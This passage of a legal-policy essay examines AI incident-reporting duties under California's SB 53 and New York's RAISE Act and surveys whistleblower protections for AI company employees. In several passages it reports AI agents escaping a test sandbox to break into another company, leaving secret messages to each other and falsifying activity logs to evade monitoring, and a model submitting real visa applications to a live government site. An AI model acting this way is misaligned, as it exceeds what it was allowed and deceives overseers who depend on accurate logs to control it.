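A chatbot that encourages a child to self-harm is a closer case, because the child may be injured or die. The developer would have to report a death that resulted from a loss of control, but neither act defines that term. The family's lawyer might argue that a model is out of control if it behaves contrary to its safety training. The more natural reading is that a developer still controls a model it can correct or switch off, however badly the model behaves. The family's argument may succeed in an unusual case, but a company's lawyers are unlikely to adopt it voluntarily.

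Other laws may require a report or notice. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that California's data-breach law requires hacked companies to disclose a breach. A leak of chats may therefore trigger that law if it covers the kind of data leaked. SB 243, a 2025 California statute on companion chatbots, requires operators to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027. The reports must include the total number of times operators referred users to crisis services, which does not show what happened to a particular child.

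A newer statute, SB 1119, adds independent child-safety audits for companion chatbots and lets a child who suffers actual harm sue, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). None of these reporting duties obviously covers the biased hiring model. California's SB 947, also from 2026, forbids employers from relying solely on automated systems when they discipline or dismiss workers, but it does not require the model's developer to disclose a fault it has found.

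The European Union takes a broader approach, since its "serious incidents" include some breaches of fundamental-rights law.

### The test in 2026

SB 53 had been in force for about half a year when the Hugging Face break-in tested its definition of a reportable incident. The break-in involved OpenAI models working as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts soon afterwards.

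Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said at an August 10 hearing that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, Pho wrote in Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office told the outlet that the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies.

The state's conclusion is easy to accept for most of the definition, because the published accounts mention no death or injury and nothing suggests damage close to $1 billion. It is harder to accept on deception. KQED reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only deception in evaluations designed to elicit it, and OpenAI's test measured how well its models could hack. According to Mission Local, an investigation by the research nonprofit METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts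 of their activity logs, which looks like an attempt to subvert monitoring.

OpenAI could answer that a hacking test with the usual safeguards off encourages such conduct, or that the episode did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Both answers are open to dispute. Snow also spoke before METR and Redwood Research, another research group, published their findings in late August. A covered employee who believed that the falsified logs had to be reported would therefore have had a fair argument that they had reasonable cause, even if a court later agreed with the state.

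No law required OpenAI to report the incident, so the company largely determined what outsiders learned. Mission Local reported that OpenAI limited the investigators to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards or its response had worked. Attorney General Rob Bonta has since announced his own investigation, so an incident that companies need not report can still draw official scrutiny once it is public.

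Later disclosures showed the same gap. In October, Hoefer writes, Anthropic revealed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website instead of a practice form. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself told the government. Nobody was hurt, so the episode would not ordinarily have been a critical safety incident in either state, and New York's reporting duty was not yet in force. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report after such breakouts.

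These events are good evidence that a definition based mainly on harm that has already happened misses important warnings, even about the severe risks the two acts are meant to address. They are weaker evidence of how often such warnings occur, because only disclosed incidents can be counted. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends that mandatory reports include near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, rules on which data developers must preserve, and trials of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. According to the brief, the public had learned of the recent incidents only from independent researchers, companies' own statements, companies that the agents had breached, and government evaluators.

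### California's response

In July, Senator Wiener told KQED that he still thought SB 53, his own law, was strong, but that the work wasn't finished. By September, he was telling Mission Local that the incident "would have been covered by SB 1047", the stricter bill that Newsom had vetoed, because that bill had several triggers. Bores, the sponsor of New York's act, also called the veto a mistake. Both men were defending positions they had long held, and Wiener was running for Congress. Two members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they did not regret it, and Khanna argued that regulation belongs at the federal level. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

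OpenAI, which had fought SB 53, asked California on August 21 to strengthen it. Constantin reported that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined these incidents as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

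The second part of the request matters more than the first, because SB 53's reporting form already includes a question about internal use and the duty to report is not limited to released models. The Hugging Face break-in fell outside the law mainly because it caused no injury or catastrophic harm. OpenAI's wording would remove that requirement for attacks on other companies' data, but would do little for anyone else. The visa applications would probably not qualify, because the model appears to have used an open website, and neither would an ordinary leak of users' chats from OpenAI's own servers.

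California Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued on September 18, directed the state's Government Operations Agency to recommend possible amendments to AI safety law by November 16. One would widen the definition of critical safety incident to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. The order also requested advice on on-site audits by independent organizations and a "kill switch" for frontier models. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, noted that this revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. The order cannot itself change the statute.

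The recommendations made on November 18 include expanded incident reporting, baseline safety standards set by the state, power to order an emergency shutdown, and power to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They remain proposals until the Legislature acts. The main proposals concern the safety and control of powerful models, not biased decisions or leaks of personal data.

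No law that Newsom signed in 2026 appears to have changed SB 53's reporting rules. Two of the new statutes address related subjects. SB 813 sets up a system of independent organizations to assess AI models for risk, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. Neither WilmerHale's review of the session nor the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes an amendment to the definition of critical safety incident. The timing also suggests that the rules did not change. The Legislature finished its session on August 31, ten days after OpenAI's request, and the governor's advisers were still recommending broader reporting in November, well after his deadline for signing bills.

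Widening the definition in the reporting chapter could help employees as well as regulators. A company that hid a newly reportable breakout would violate the act, and a covered employee could report the violation without having to show a catastrophic risk. To expand the group of covered employees, the Legislature would also have to change the Labor Code, which has its own definition.

### Illinois and the work of implementation

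AEI's October 2026 comparison describes the Illinois, California and New York laws as combining transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer may therefore have to report a single event to all three states. The three laws do not all protect whistleblowers, since New York's act has no such provision.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, published on November 10, 2026, is the most detailed examination of how to put such laws into practice. It describes SB 53 as an answer to a dilemma. Governments may lock in bad rules if they regulate AI too early, but may leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose what they find, and the state checks their claims. Ziosi and the other writers expect incidents like those of 2026 to become more frequent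 and more consequential. They call the law a critical first step and conclude that California will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

They also treat triage, sorting incident information by urgency and importance, as one of the early choices that will shape California's oversight for years. Triage requires staff who can tell a minor fault from a warning of something worse. One member of the writing group, Michael Chen, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic, one of the companies that would file reports.

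The office may have received few reports so far. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that no frontier company had met the reporting thresholds when the law passed. She added that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. California's first annual summary, due in 2027, may show whether companies reported any incidents in the year their models began breaking into other companies' systems.

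## General whistleblower law in California and New York

Most employees who report wrongdoing at an AI company will have to rely on laws that cover every industry. California's main law of this kind is section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, and New York's is section 740 of its Labor Law. Both protect employees who report a reasonable suspicion that their employer is breaking the law. Only New York's also protects reports of some dangers that arise from lawful conduct.

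### Reports of illegal conduct in California

Section 1102.5, which FindLaw reproduces, prohibits an employer from retaliating against an employee for disclosing information that the employee has reasonable cause to believe reveals a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule or regulation. The section sets no threshold of harm and does not limit the kind of law, so it protects a report of unpaid overtime as well as a report of a hidden safety incident.

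Section 1102.5 protects reports to a government or law enforcement agency, to anyone with authority over the employee, or to a colleague with authority to investigate, discover or correct the violation. That colleague doesn't have to be a covered employee, as they would under SB 53, so Devin Kim's report to xAI's legal department fits more easily under section 1102.5, as long as someone there had authority to investigate. Neither law protects a report to a journalist.

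California's legislature widened the section in stages. The original 1984 version protected only reports to the government (Liu, 2023, *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc*). In 2003, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the legislature added protection for employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity. In 2013, it added protection for internal reports.

Section 1102.5 now also forbids an employer to punish someone it suspects has reported or is about to report, and it protects employees whose relatives made a report. LawAI criticized SB 53 for leaving out family members, because many couples in the San Francisco Bay Area both work in AI. Section 1102.5 partly fills that gap by forbidding an employer to retaliate against one spouse because the other reported illegal conduct, and its wording does not require the two to work for the same company.

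Section 1102.5 applies whether or not reporting is part of the employee's job, so a company can't avoid it by arguing that a safety researcher who reported a problem was only doing what researchers are paid to do.

The exception for trade secrets is more worrying. The section does not apply to policies that keep trade secrets confidential, or to an employer's action against someone who violates that confidentiality. Much of the evidence of wrongdoing at an AI company, such as training data or unpublished test results, could be a trade secret. The company could say that it fired an engineer for handing over files, not for making the report. California courts interpret the Labor Code liberally in favor of employees, so a court would probably resist a reading that let companies hide any violation by calling it secret. Still, an engineer who describes the violation takes less risk than one who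 copies the technical files.

### Known problems and mere disagreements

The California Supreme Court decided in *Kolla's* whether an employee "discloses" something that the listener already knows. A bartender at a nightclub in Orange County complained to the owner that he had not paid her for three shifts. According to the state's complaint, which the nightclub never answered, the owner fired her and threatened to report her to the immigration authorities. A court of appeal held that section 1102.5 did not protect her because the owner already knew about the unpaid wages.

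The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Liu reasoned that "disclose" can mean to make something openly known, even if the listener already knows it. The lower court's reading would have denied protection to an employee who knowingly repeated a colleague's report, and investigators would have lost corroborating evidence. It would also have discouraged employees from confronting the person best placed to fix the problem.

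The ruling is useful at AI companies, where many people may know about a fault before anyone formally objects to it. An engineer who tells the chief executive that a product breaks privacy law has the same protection even if four colleagues have already reported it.

Liu also limited the section to cases where the employee's belief that someone broke the law is objectively reasonable. This excludes mere disagreements over "discretionary decisions, policy choices, interpersonal dynamics" and similar matters. An engineer who is fired for arguing that a launch is premature has no claim under section 1102.5 if they had no reason to think the launch was unlawful.

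### Proof and remedies in California

Employers can usually find some fault in a worker's record, so the burden of proof often decides these cases. Kruger (2022), in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.*, explained how that burden works in California. Wallen Lawson sold PPG's paint through Lowe's stores. He alleged that his supervisor told him to tint slow-selling paint to colors that no customer had ordered, so that the stores would have to sell it at a deep discount and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson complained twice to the company's anonymous ethics hotline. PPG investigated and eventually stopped the practice, but it kept Lawson under the same supervisor and fired him some months later, citing poor performance.

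A federal trial court ruled for PPG because Lawson could not show that the company's stated reason was a pretext. The California Supreme Court held that this was the wrong test and that section 1102.6 of the Labor Code applies instead. Under that section, the employee need only show that the report was a contributing factor in the punishment, even if the employer was also genuinely dissatisfied with the employee's work. The employer must then justify the punishment by clear and convincing evidence. SB 53 later copied this burden of proof for covered employees. The court did not decide whether Lawson should win.

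An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages under section 1105 of the Labor Code, which gives section 1102.5 a firmer basis for compensation than SB 53's own clause. An amendment in effect since 2021 also lets the court award attorney's fees, a change that Smith (2026), in *Labor Code 1102.5 California*, says made many good claims financially worth pursuing. The amendment also gave employees a year, instead of six months, to complain to the state's Labor Commissioner.

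The employer may also owe a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation. Under the current text this money goes to the employee, though Liu's opinion describes it as going to the state. Smith adds that since 2024 the law has presumed retaliation when a punishment closely follows a protected report, unless the employer rebuts the presumption. This presumption is in section 98.6, a wider ban on retaliation that also covers these reports, rather than in section 1102.5 itself.

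A fired employee can also bring a court-made claim for wrongful discharge in violation of public policy. The policy must rest on a constitution, statute or regulation, so the claim does not protect every warning about something harmful. But it has sometimes protected employees when the whistleblower statute did not. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), an inspector of aircraft parts had complained only to his employer, and section 1102.5 did not then protect internal reports. The California Supreme Court let him sue because federal aviation safety regulations expressed a fundamental public policy.

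### How SB 53 preserves the general law

Subdivision (j) of SB 53's section 1107.1 keeps section 1102.5 available to employees who are not covered employees. In FindLaw's text, it states that section 1107.1 does not "impair or limit" section 1102.5. Even a recruiter, who has no responsibility for safety risks, can therefore report under section 1102.5 that the company hid a critical safety incident.

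The preserving clause also mentions violations of the whistleblower chapter itself. If the company fires a safety researcher for a protected warning, any colleague who reasonably believes the firing was illegal can report it under section 1102.5.

Section 1102.5 protects reports of violations of other laws, so its protection grows whenever a legislature or agency creates a new duty. LawAI points out that SB 53 now lets employees correct a company's false public statements about its safety framework. They could not do so before because no specific rule prohibited such statements. Any wider reporting duty that California adopts would extend every employee's protection in the same way, without a change to the Labor Code.

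Bullock and Arnold (2025) anticipated this overlap in *Whistleblower Protections Comments*. In April 2025, they told the expert group advising California that a special law for AI employees who report violations "would likely be redundant" unless it added something new, such as protection for reports of danger. SB 53 added that protection, but only for covered employees who report catastrophic risks. It also requires notices of employees' rights and, at large developers, an anonymous internal reporting channel. LawAI thinks other employees would be protected if they used this channel to report illegal conduct, though a company might not give them access.

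### What California leaves out

Section 1102.5 does not protect an employee who reports harmful conduct that they know is lawful. If a company knows that its product is hurting people in a way that no legislature or regulator has addressed, an employee who reports this to a state agency is protected only if they reasonably believe that an existing law forbids it. The protection applies even if that belief is wrong, which helps when the law is unsettled, as it often is for new technology.

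California's expert group recognized the problem, but its draft report seemed to suggest protecting reports of danger only when the company had broken its own policies. Bullock and Arnold objected that such a rule would give companies a reason to adopt weak policies. Staff at a company with no written safety commitments would have the least protection, because the company would have no commitments to break. They recommended basing protection on how serious and how likely the danger is, as other whistleblower laws do.

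Section 1102.5 may not protect contractors. It protects an "employee", and LawAI reads it as excluding contractors. That reading is probably right for a genuinely self-employed red-teamer, but too simple for people who work through an agency. The section defines "employer" to include a client employer, which is broadly a business that gets workers from a labor contractor to do its usual work. A tester employed by a staffing agency and placed at an AI company may therefore have a claim against the AI company as well as the agency.

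### New York's wider law

New York's section 740 used to protect very few people, because an employee had to report an actual violation of law that created a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Nixon Peabody's *New York expands protections for whistleblowers* (2021) contrasts this with the new law, under which a reasonable belief is enough. The old conditions defeated many claims. Goetz (2025), in *Cueto v Jura Pentium Inc*, cites the case of a worker who lost because the customs violations he complained about did not affect public health. The legislature's papers for the amendment noted that someone who reported sexual harassment or tax evasion could have "no protection in law".

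The amended section took effect on January 26, 2022. Smith (2022), in *New York Significantly Expands Its Whistleblower Law*, called it one of the most expansive in the country. The current text, in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, protects an employee who discloses, or threatens to disclose, an activity, policy or practice of the employer that the employee reasonably believes either:

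- violates a law, rule or regulation; or
- poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety".

The second ground does not require a violation. Unlike SB 53's rule on danger, it applies in every industry and to every kind of employee.

New York's definition of "employee" includes former employees and individual independent contractors who do not employ anyone. A freelance red-teamer in New York therefore has much stronger protection than one in California. The law also protects former employees from actions that would damage their current or future employment, so a company may not blacklist someone who reported it after leaving.

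Section 740 also protects people who object to the conduct or refuse to take part in it, and people who give evidence to a public body investigating it. Its definition of a public body includes Congress and any of its members, whereas SB 53 protects reports to a "federal authority" without defining the term, which leaves unclear whether Congress counts. Neither section 740 nor section 1102.5 mentions reports to the press.

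"Law, rule or regulation" includes executive orders and the decisions of courts and agencies, but Goetz held that it does not include a company's internal policies or nonbinding official guidelines. An AI company's voluntary safety promises are internal policies. From January 1, 2027, however, the RAISE Act will require large frontier developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so an employee who reports a breach of the framework will be reporting a violation of law.

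Section 740 is less useful across the industry than its breadth suggests, because most of the major AI developers are in California, as MultiState notes. An employee who works there under a California contract will normally have to rely on that state's narrower law.

### Trying the employer first

New York imposes a condition that California does not. Before going to a public body, the employee must make a good-faith effort to bring the matter to a supervisor's attention and give the employer a reasonable opportunity to correct it. Employees who skip this step can lose their protection for the outside report. The duty does not apply in five situations:

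- there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety;
- the employee reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to destruction of evidence or other concealment;
- the conduct could reasonably be expected to endanger the welfare of a minor;
- the employee reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would result in physical harm to someone;
- the employee reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not correct the problem.

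The last exception may be the most useful at an AI company, where managers often hear about a risk from their own safety staff and decide to go ahead. The first exception is less safe than it looks, because it requires that an imminent and serious danger exist and does not mention the employee's belief. An employee who misjudges how soon a model might cause harm could fall outside it.

Because of this duty, an employee who uses the New York attorney general's portal for anonymous complaints without first raising the matter internally may have no protection under section 740 if the company works out who complained. But raising it internally makes the employee an obvious suspect once investigators arrive. Employees who want both anonymity and legal protection need to fit within one of the exceptions.

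### Remedies in New York

A New York employee has two years to sue and a right to a jury trial. The court may order the employer to stop the retaliation, give the employee the same or an equivalent job, and restore benefits and seniority. If the employee cannot return, the court may award future pay instead. It may also award lost wages, attorney's fees, a civil penalty of up to $10,000 and, if the violation was willful, malicious or wanton, punitive damages. For a company with billions in revenue, punitive damages are a more serious threat than the civil penalty.

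New York's rules of proof are less favorable to employees than California's. Section 740 gives the employer a defense if it acted on grounds other than the protected report, but does not require clear and convincing evidence of those grounds. An employee with a mixed performance record, such as Lawson, would probably find it harder to win in New York. The court may also order an employee who sues to pay the employer's legal fees if the claim had no basis in law or fact.

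### Whether danger to a few people is enough

LawAI wrote that New York's law covers significant harm to even a single person. It can when the employee suspects a violation of law, because no harm is then required. When the employee reports only a danger, the cases make it doubtful that harm to one person is enough.

Nicole Cueto complained in January 2024 that her manager had come to the office with a persistent cough and was working close to colleagues without a mask. The company sent the manager home for the rest of the day and fired Cueto about two weeks later. She argued that the manager's illness had endangered the staff and the people they might infect.

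Goetz dismissed her claim in June 2025. He found that Cueto could not reasonably have believed the company was breaking the law, because the state's emergency pandemic orders had expired in 2021, and that the alleged danger to the public was too speculative. He also relied on earlier decisions in which courts had usually read "public" to mean the public at large, refused to treat a co-worker's assault as a public danger, and required "a certain quantum of dangerous activity".

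An appellate court had reached the opposite result in *Lawlor v. Wymbs* (2023), which Goetz distinguished. The employer in that case had let an outsider into the workplace without a mask early in the pandemic, before vaccines were available. Few people were in the room in either case, but in *Lawlor* a deadly virus could easily have spread from them to their families and anyone else they met.

*Cueto* is weak authority because it is an unpublished decision of a trial court, which New York calls the Supreme Court, and Goetz found no earlier state decision that analyzed the amended section. But the phrase about public danger is the same as in the old law, and he saw no sign in the legislative history that lawmakers meant to widen it. The Illinois law, as Bullock and Arnold quote it, protects reports of danger to "employees, public health, or safety". The phrase in Section 740 does not mention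 employees, which makes it harder to argue that a danger confined to one office is enough.

None of the decisions that Goetz discusses involves a product that millions of people use. An AI model can expose far more people to a danger than it is likely to hurt. Suppose an employee has test results showing that a chatbot will probably give dangerous medical advice to a few of its ten million users. Any user could be among those few, so this is much closer to a danger to the public at large than a fight between two colleagues is. A fault that threatens one identified customer is a weaker case.

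Section 740 is best read as requiring a danger to the public but no minimum number of victims, a threshold far below SB 53's. The danger must concern health or safety, and the employee needs evidence that it is real and specific. A purely financial harm, or a loss of privacy with no physical risk, would not ordinarily be enough unless the employee also suspected a violation of law.

### The clause New York removed

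When Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act, his memo listed four requirements for AI companies, including that they not fire employees who flag risks. *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025), published by Whistleblower Network News on May 12, described the clause containing this protection, section 1422. The version that the legislature passed in June did not include the clause. Mowshowitz's *RTFB the RAISE Act* (2025), which goes through the passed bill in detail, mentions no employee protections. Governor Hochul signed that version, print B, in December, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). The legislature had therefore removed the clause months before she negotiated her own changes.

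According to MultiState, Bores explained that his office believed New York labor law already covered "most (if not all) of the conduct" in the whistleblower section. Readers can check this reason against the text of section 1422, which survives in print A, the earlier version on the New York State Senate's website.

| | Deleted section 1422 | Section 740 |
|---|---|---|
| Employers bound | Large AI developers, their contractors and subcontractors | All employers |
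| Workers protected | Employees and corporate officers, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on the risk of critical harm | Employees, former employees and individual contractors |
| Subject of the report | Unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm | Any suspected violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
| Recipients | The developer or the attorney general | A supervisor or any public body |
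| Duty to try the employer first | No | Yes, before going to a public body, with five exceptions |
| Ban on preventing reports | Yes | No express ban |
| Main remedies | Temporary court orders and a penalty of up to $10,000, paid to the employee | Reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees, a penalty of up to $10,000 and punitive damages |

"Critical harm" meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or through a model committing certain crimes with limited human intervention. Section 1422 would therefore not have protected an employee who reported bias, a data leak or a danger to a few consumers, so removing it did not reduce that employee's protection.

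Bores's reason also largely holds for severe risks. If an employee reasonably believes that a model is about to help someone release a deadly virus, the danger to public health is obvious, and section 740 offers better remedies than the deleted clause did. Bullock and Arnold's redundancy argument is stronger in New York than in California because New York's general law already covered reports of danger.

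Section 740 covers most, but not all, of the warnings that Section 1422 protected. Section 1422 protected an employee who warned of a billion-dollar loss even if no one's health was at risk. Suppose an employee warned that a model could empty thousands of bank accounts without human help. Section 740 would protect the warning only if the employee reasonably believed that the company itself was breaking a law, and a company does not clearly break one by building a model that might later steal.

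Section 740 may also fail to cover risks that are severe but unlikely. An analyst might estimate a 2 percent chance that a new model would enable an attack that killed thousands of people. Many people would call that an unreasonable risk, which was enough under section 1422. But a court might not call it a "substantial and specific" danger under section 740, especially since New York judges have rejected claims they thought speculative. The courts have not yet decided how the phrase applies to such risks.

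The other losses concern who is protected and how, which Bores's remark about "conduct" did not address. Section 740 covers practices "of the employer", so it may not help someone who works for an outside testing firm and reports what an AI company is doing. Section 1422 expressly forbade a developer's contractors to retaliate against their own staff for reporting this. It also protected unpaid advisers, let employees go straight to the attorney general, and barred companies from preventing disclosures. A confidentiality agreement that stopped an employee from warning the attorney general about critical harm would have violated that ban. Under section 740, the employee would normally have to wait until the company threatened or punished them before bringing a claim.

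## Federal whistleblower law and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act

No general federal law protects private-sector employees who report wrongdoing. Congress has passed separate laws for particular subjects, such as securities fraud and railroad safety, and the Labor Department alone enforces more than twenty of them. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that warnings about AI safety generally fall outside these laws, which is broadly right when the danger breaks no law. But an employee who reports bias, a privacy problem or an unsafe product can sometimes claim protection under one of them, and none requires the reported harm to approach 50 deaths.

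### Securities law

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the Enron scandal. Section 806 forbids publicly traded companies from retaliating against employees who report conduct they reasonably believe is mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or a violation of a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule or another federal law on fraud against shareholders. Employees may report to a federal agency, Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate.

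The section applies in every industry, including software. An engineer who reports only that a chatbot is dangerous has no claim under it, but probably would have one after reporting that the company told investors the chatbot had passed safety tests it had failed.

Deceiving customers may also count, because wire fraud is on the list. A company that knowingly makes false promises about privacy to sell subscriptions online could be committing wire fraud. The Labor Department's Administrative Review Board held in *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011) that the fraud need not involve shareholders, though some courts have disagreed.

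Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley covers Meta and Google's owner, Alphabet, because they are publicly traded. It covers a privately held developer only if that developer works for a public company. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the section to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court extended it to employees of a public company's private contractors in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014).

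The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 applies to private employers too, since the law on securities fraud also covers sales of private shares. Dodd-Frank offers double back pay and lets employees sue directly in federal court, but it protects only people who have reported to the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), a vice president said his company had fired him for telling senior managers about suspected securities violations. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect him, because he had not told the SEC before he lost his job. He had also missed the 180-day deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint.

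An employee of a private AI company who suspects that the company is misleading its investors will usually tell a manager first, and at that point they may have no protection under either statute.

### Agreements that keep employees from the SEC

Under SEC Rule 21F-17, no one may impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to SEC staff, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies as well as public ones. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, over separation agreements that made departing employees give up whistleblower awards.

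In July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI under this rule. They alleged that the company's agreements made staff waive their right to whistleblower awards and obtain the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also objected that the company's ban on criticism made no exception for reports of securities violations. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. Senator Chuck Grassley then wrote to Sam Altman about the agreements, his office said when he introduced his own bill in 2025.

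The complaint is an allegation, but terms like those it describes would be hard to reconcile with the rule. The SEC can act before any employee suffers retaliation, so the rule can stop a company from using such agreements at all. However, it protects only communication with the SEC about securities, so a contract that prevents an engineer from telling a health agency about a dangerous chatbot does not break it.

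### Discrimination law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with at least 15 employees to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It also forbids them to punish an employee or applicant who opposes an unlawful employment practice or takes part in a proceeding about one. An employee who complains that the company's hiring model rejects qualified Black applicants is therefore opposing the kind of practice Title VII covers. The statutes on age and disability discrimination contain similar rules.

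The case is harder when an AI company sells the model to other employers, because those customers make the hiring decisions. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, said in 2016 guidance that an employer may not retaliate over opposition to a different employer's discrimination. The AI company may also be liable for discrimination itself. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge let a job applicant pursue a claim that Workday, which makes hiring software, had acted as the employers' agent.

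A fairness researcher may also lack protection if reporting discrimination is part of their ordinary job. Some courts have refused to protect such employees unless they step outside that role. A federal appeals court rejected this exception in *DeMasters v. Carilion Clinic* (2015), but the risk remains where courts have not settled the point.

Section 1057 of the Consumer Financial Protection Act may protect someone who reports that a model discriminates against borrowers, whereas Title VII does not because it concerns employment. Section 1057 covers people who work on consumer financial products, including employees of companies that provide material services to lenders. They may report a suspected violation of any law within the jurisdiction of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, either to their employer or to any federal, state or local authority. Those laws include the ban on discrimination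 in lending, some financial-privacy rules, and a ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. An engineer who builds credit-scoring models for banks therefore has better federal protection when reporting bias than a colleague who builds a general-purpose chatbot.

### Companies that sell to the government

Federal law can also protect a developer's staff if the developer has federal contracts. Gitau and colleagues cite section 4712 of title 41 of the US Code, which covers employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients. A parallel statute covers employees of defense contractors.

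Section 4712 protects reports of a violation of law related to a federal contract, and also reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The words about a federal contract do not apply to the phrase about danger. Read literally, the section could protect an employee of an AI company with a federal contract who warned about a danger to consumers, even if the government never used the product. A court might still require some connection to the contract.

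Sayidali and colleagues note that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act applies the same standard only to government employees, but contractor law already applies it to private employees. Contractor law protects disclosures only to certain recipients, who include Congress, inspectors general, law enforcement and managers responsible for investigating misconduct, but not the press.

### Cars, trains, aircraft and household products

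Federal safety law shows how Congress has protected reports of physical danger in other industries.

| Sector | Whom the law binds | What an employee may report | Possible reach over AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Certificate holders, such as airlines and aircraft makers, and their contractors and suppliers | A violation or alleged violation of federal aviation safety rules | Software suppliers to those companies |
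| Motor vehicles | Vehicle makers, parts suppliers and dealers | A defect, a failure to meet a safety standard, or a breach of a reporting duty | Driving software |
| Rail | Railroads and their contractors | A hazardous safety or security condition, or a violation of safety law | Software contractors to railroads |
| Consumer products | Makers, distributors and retailers | A suspected violation of product safety law | AI in a toy or appliance; stand-alone software is doubtful |

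None of these laws makes protection depend on a minimum number of deaths. The rail statute comes closest to covering danger in general, because a worker can report a hazardous condition without identifying a broken rule. The motor vehicle statute similarly protects a report of a defect. Aviation law is narrower because it protects reports about violations, not every report of a hazard. Federal rules cover aircraft safety in such detail, however, that a serious hazard will often involve a suspected violation. General-purpose AI has no comparable set of rules, so copying the aviation clause into AI law would leave reports of many dangers unprotected.

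The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration said in 2016 that software counts as motor vehicle equipment. The motor vehicle whistleblower law may therefore cover an engineer at a driving software company who reports a fault that could injure a single pedestrian. It would probably no longer apply if the engineer moved to a frontier developer and worked on a delivery robot that stayed off public roads.

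The consumer-product statute defines a consumer product as an "article" that people use at home, at school, in recreation or elsewhere. A talking doll with a chatbot inside is an article, and its software is arguably a component. A chatbot that people open in a browser is much harder to fit into the definition. For products that qualify, the protection is fairly broad, because companies must immediately tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about a defect that could create a substantial hazard. An employee who reasonably believes that the dollmaker is hiding such a defect can report a violation of that duty.

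### Employees who help the Federal Trade Commission

Most consumer complaints about chatbots concern a service rather than a physical product, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main federal agency that handles them. It enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which covers false promises about privacy and safety. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

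The Federal Trade Commission Act contains no rule against retaliation. An employee who loses their job after giving the FTC evidence that a company lied to its users cannot sue under that act. Congress did not pass the "FTC Whistleblower Act of 2024", which LegiPlex's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) lists among related bills from the previous Congress.

Two other federal laws offer limited protection. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This can protect disclosures of evidence such as unpublished test results, but it does not stop the company from firing the person who disclosed them. A federal criminal statute prohibits retaliation against someone for truthfully telling a law enforcement officer about a possible federal crime.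 However, the FTC's consumer cases are mostly civil, and only prosecutors can enforce the statute.

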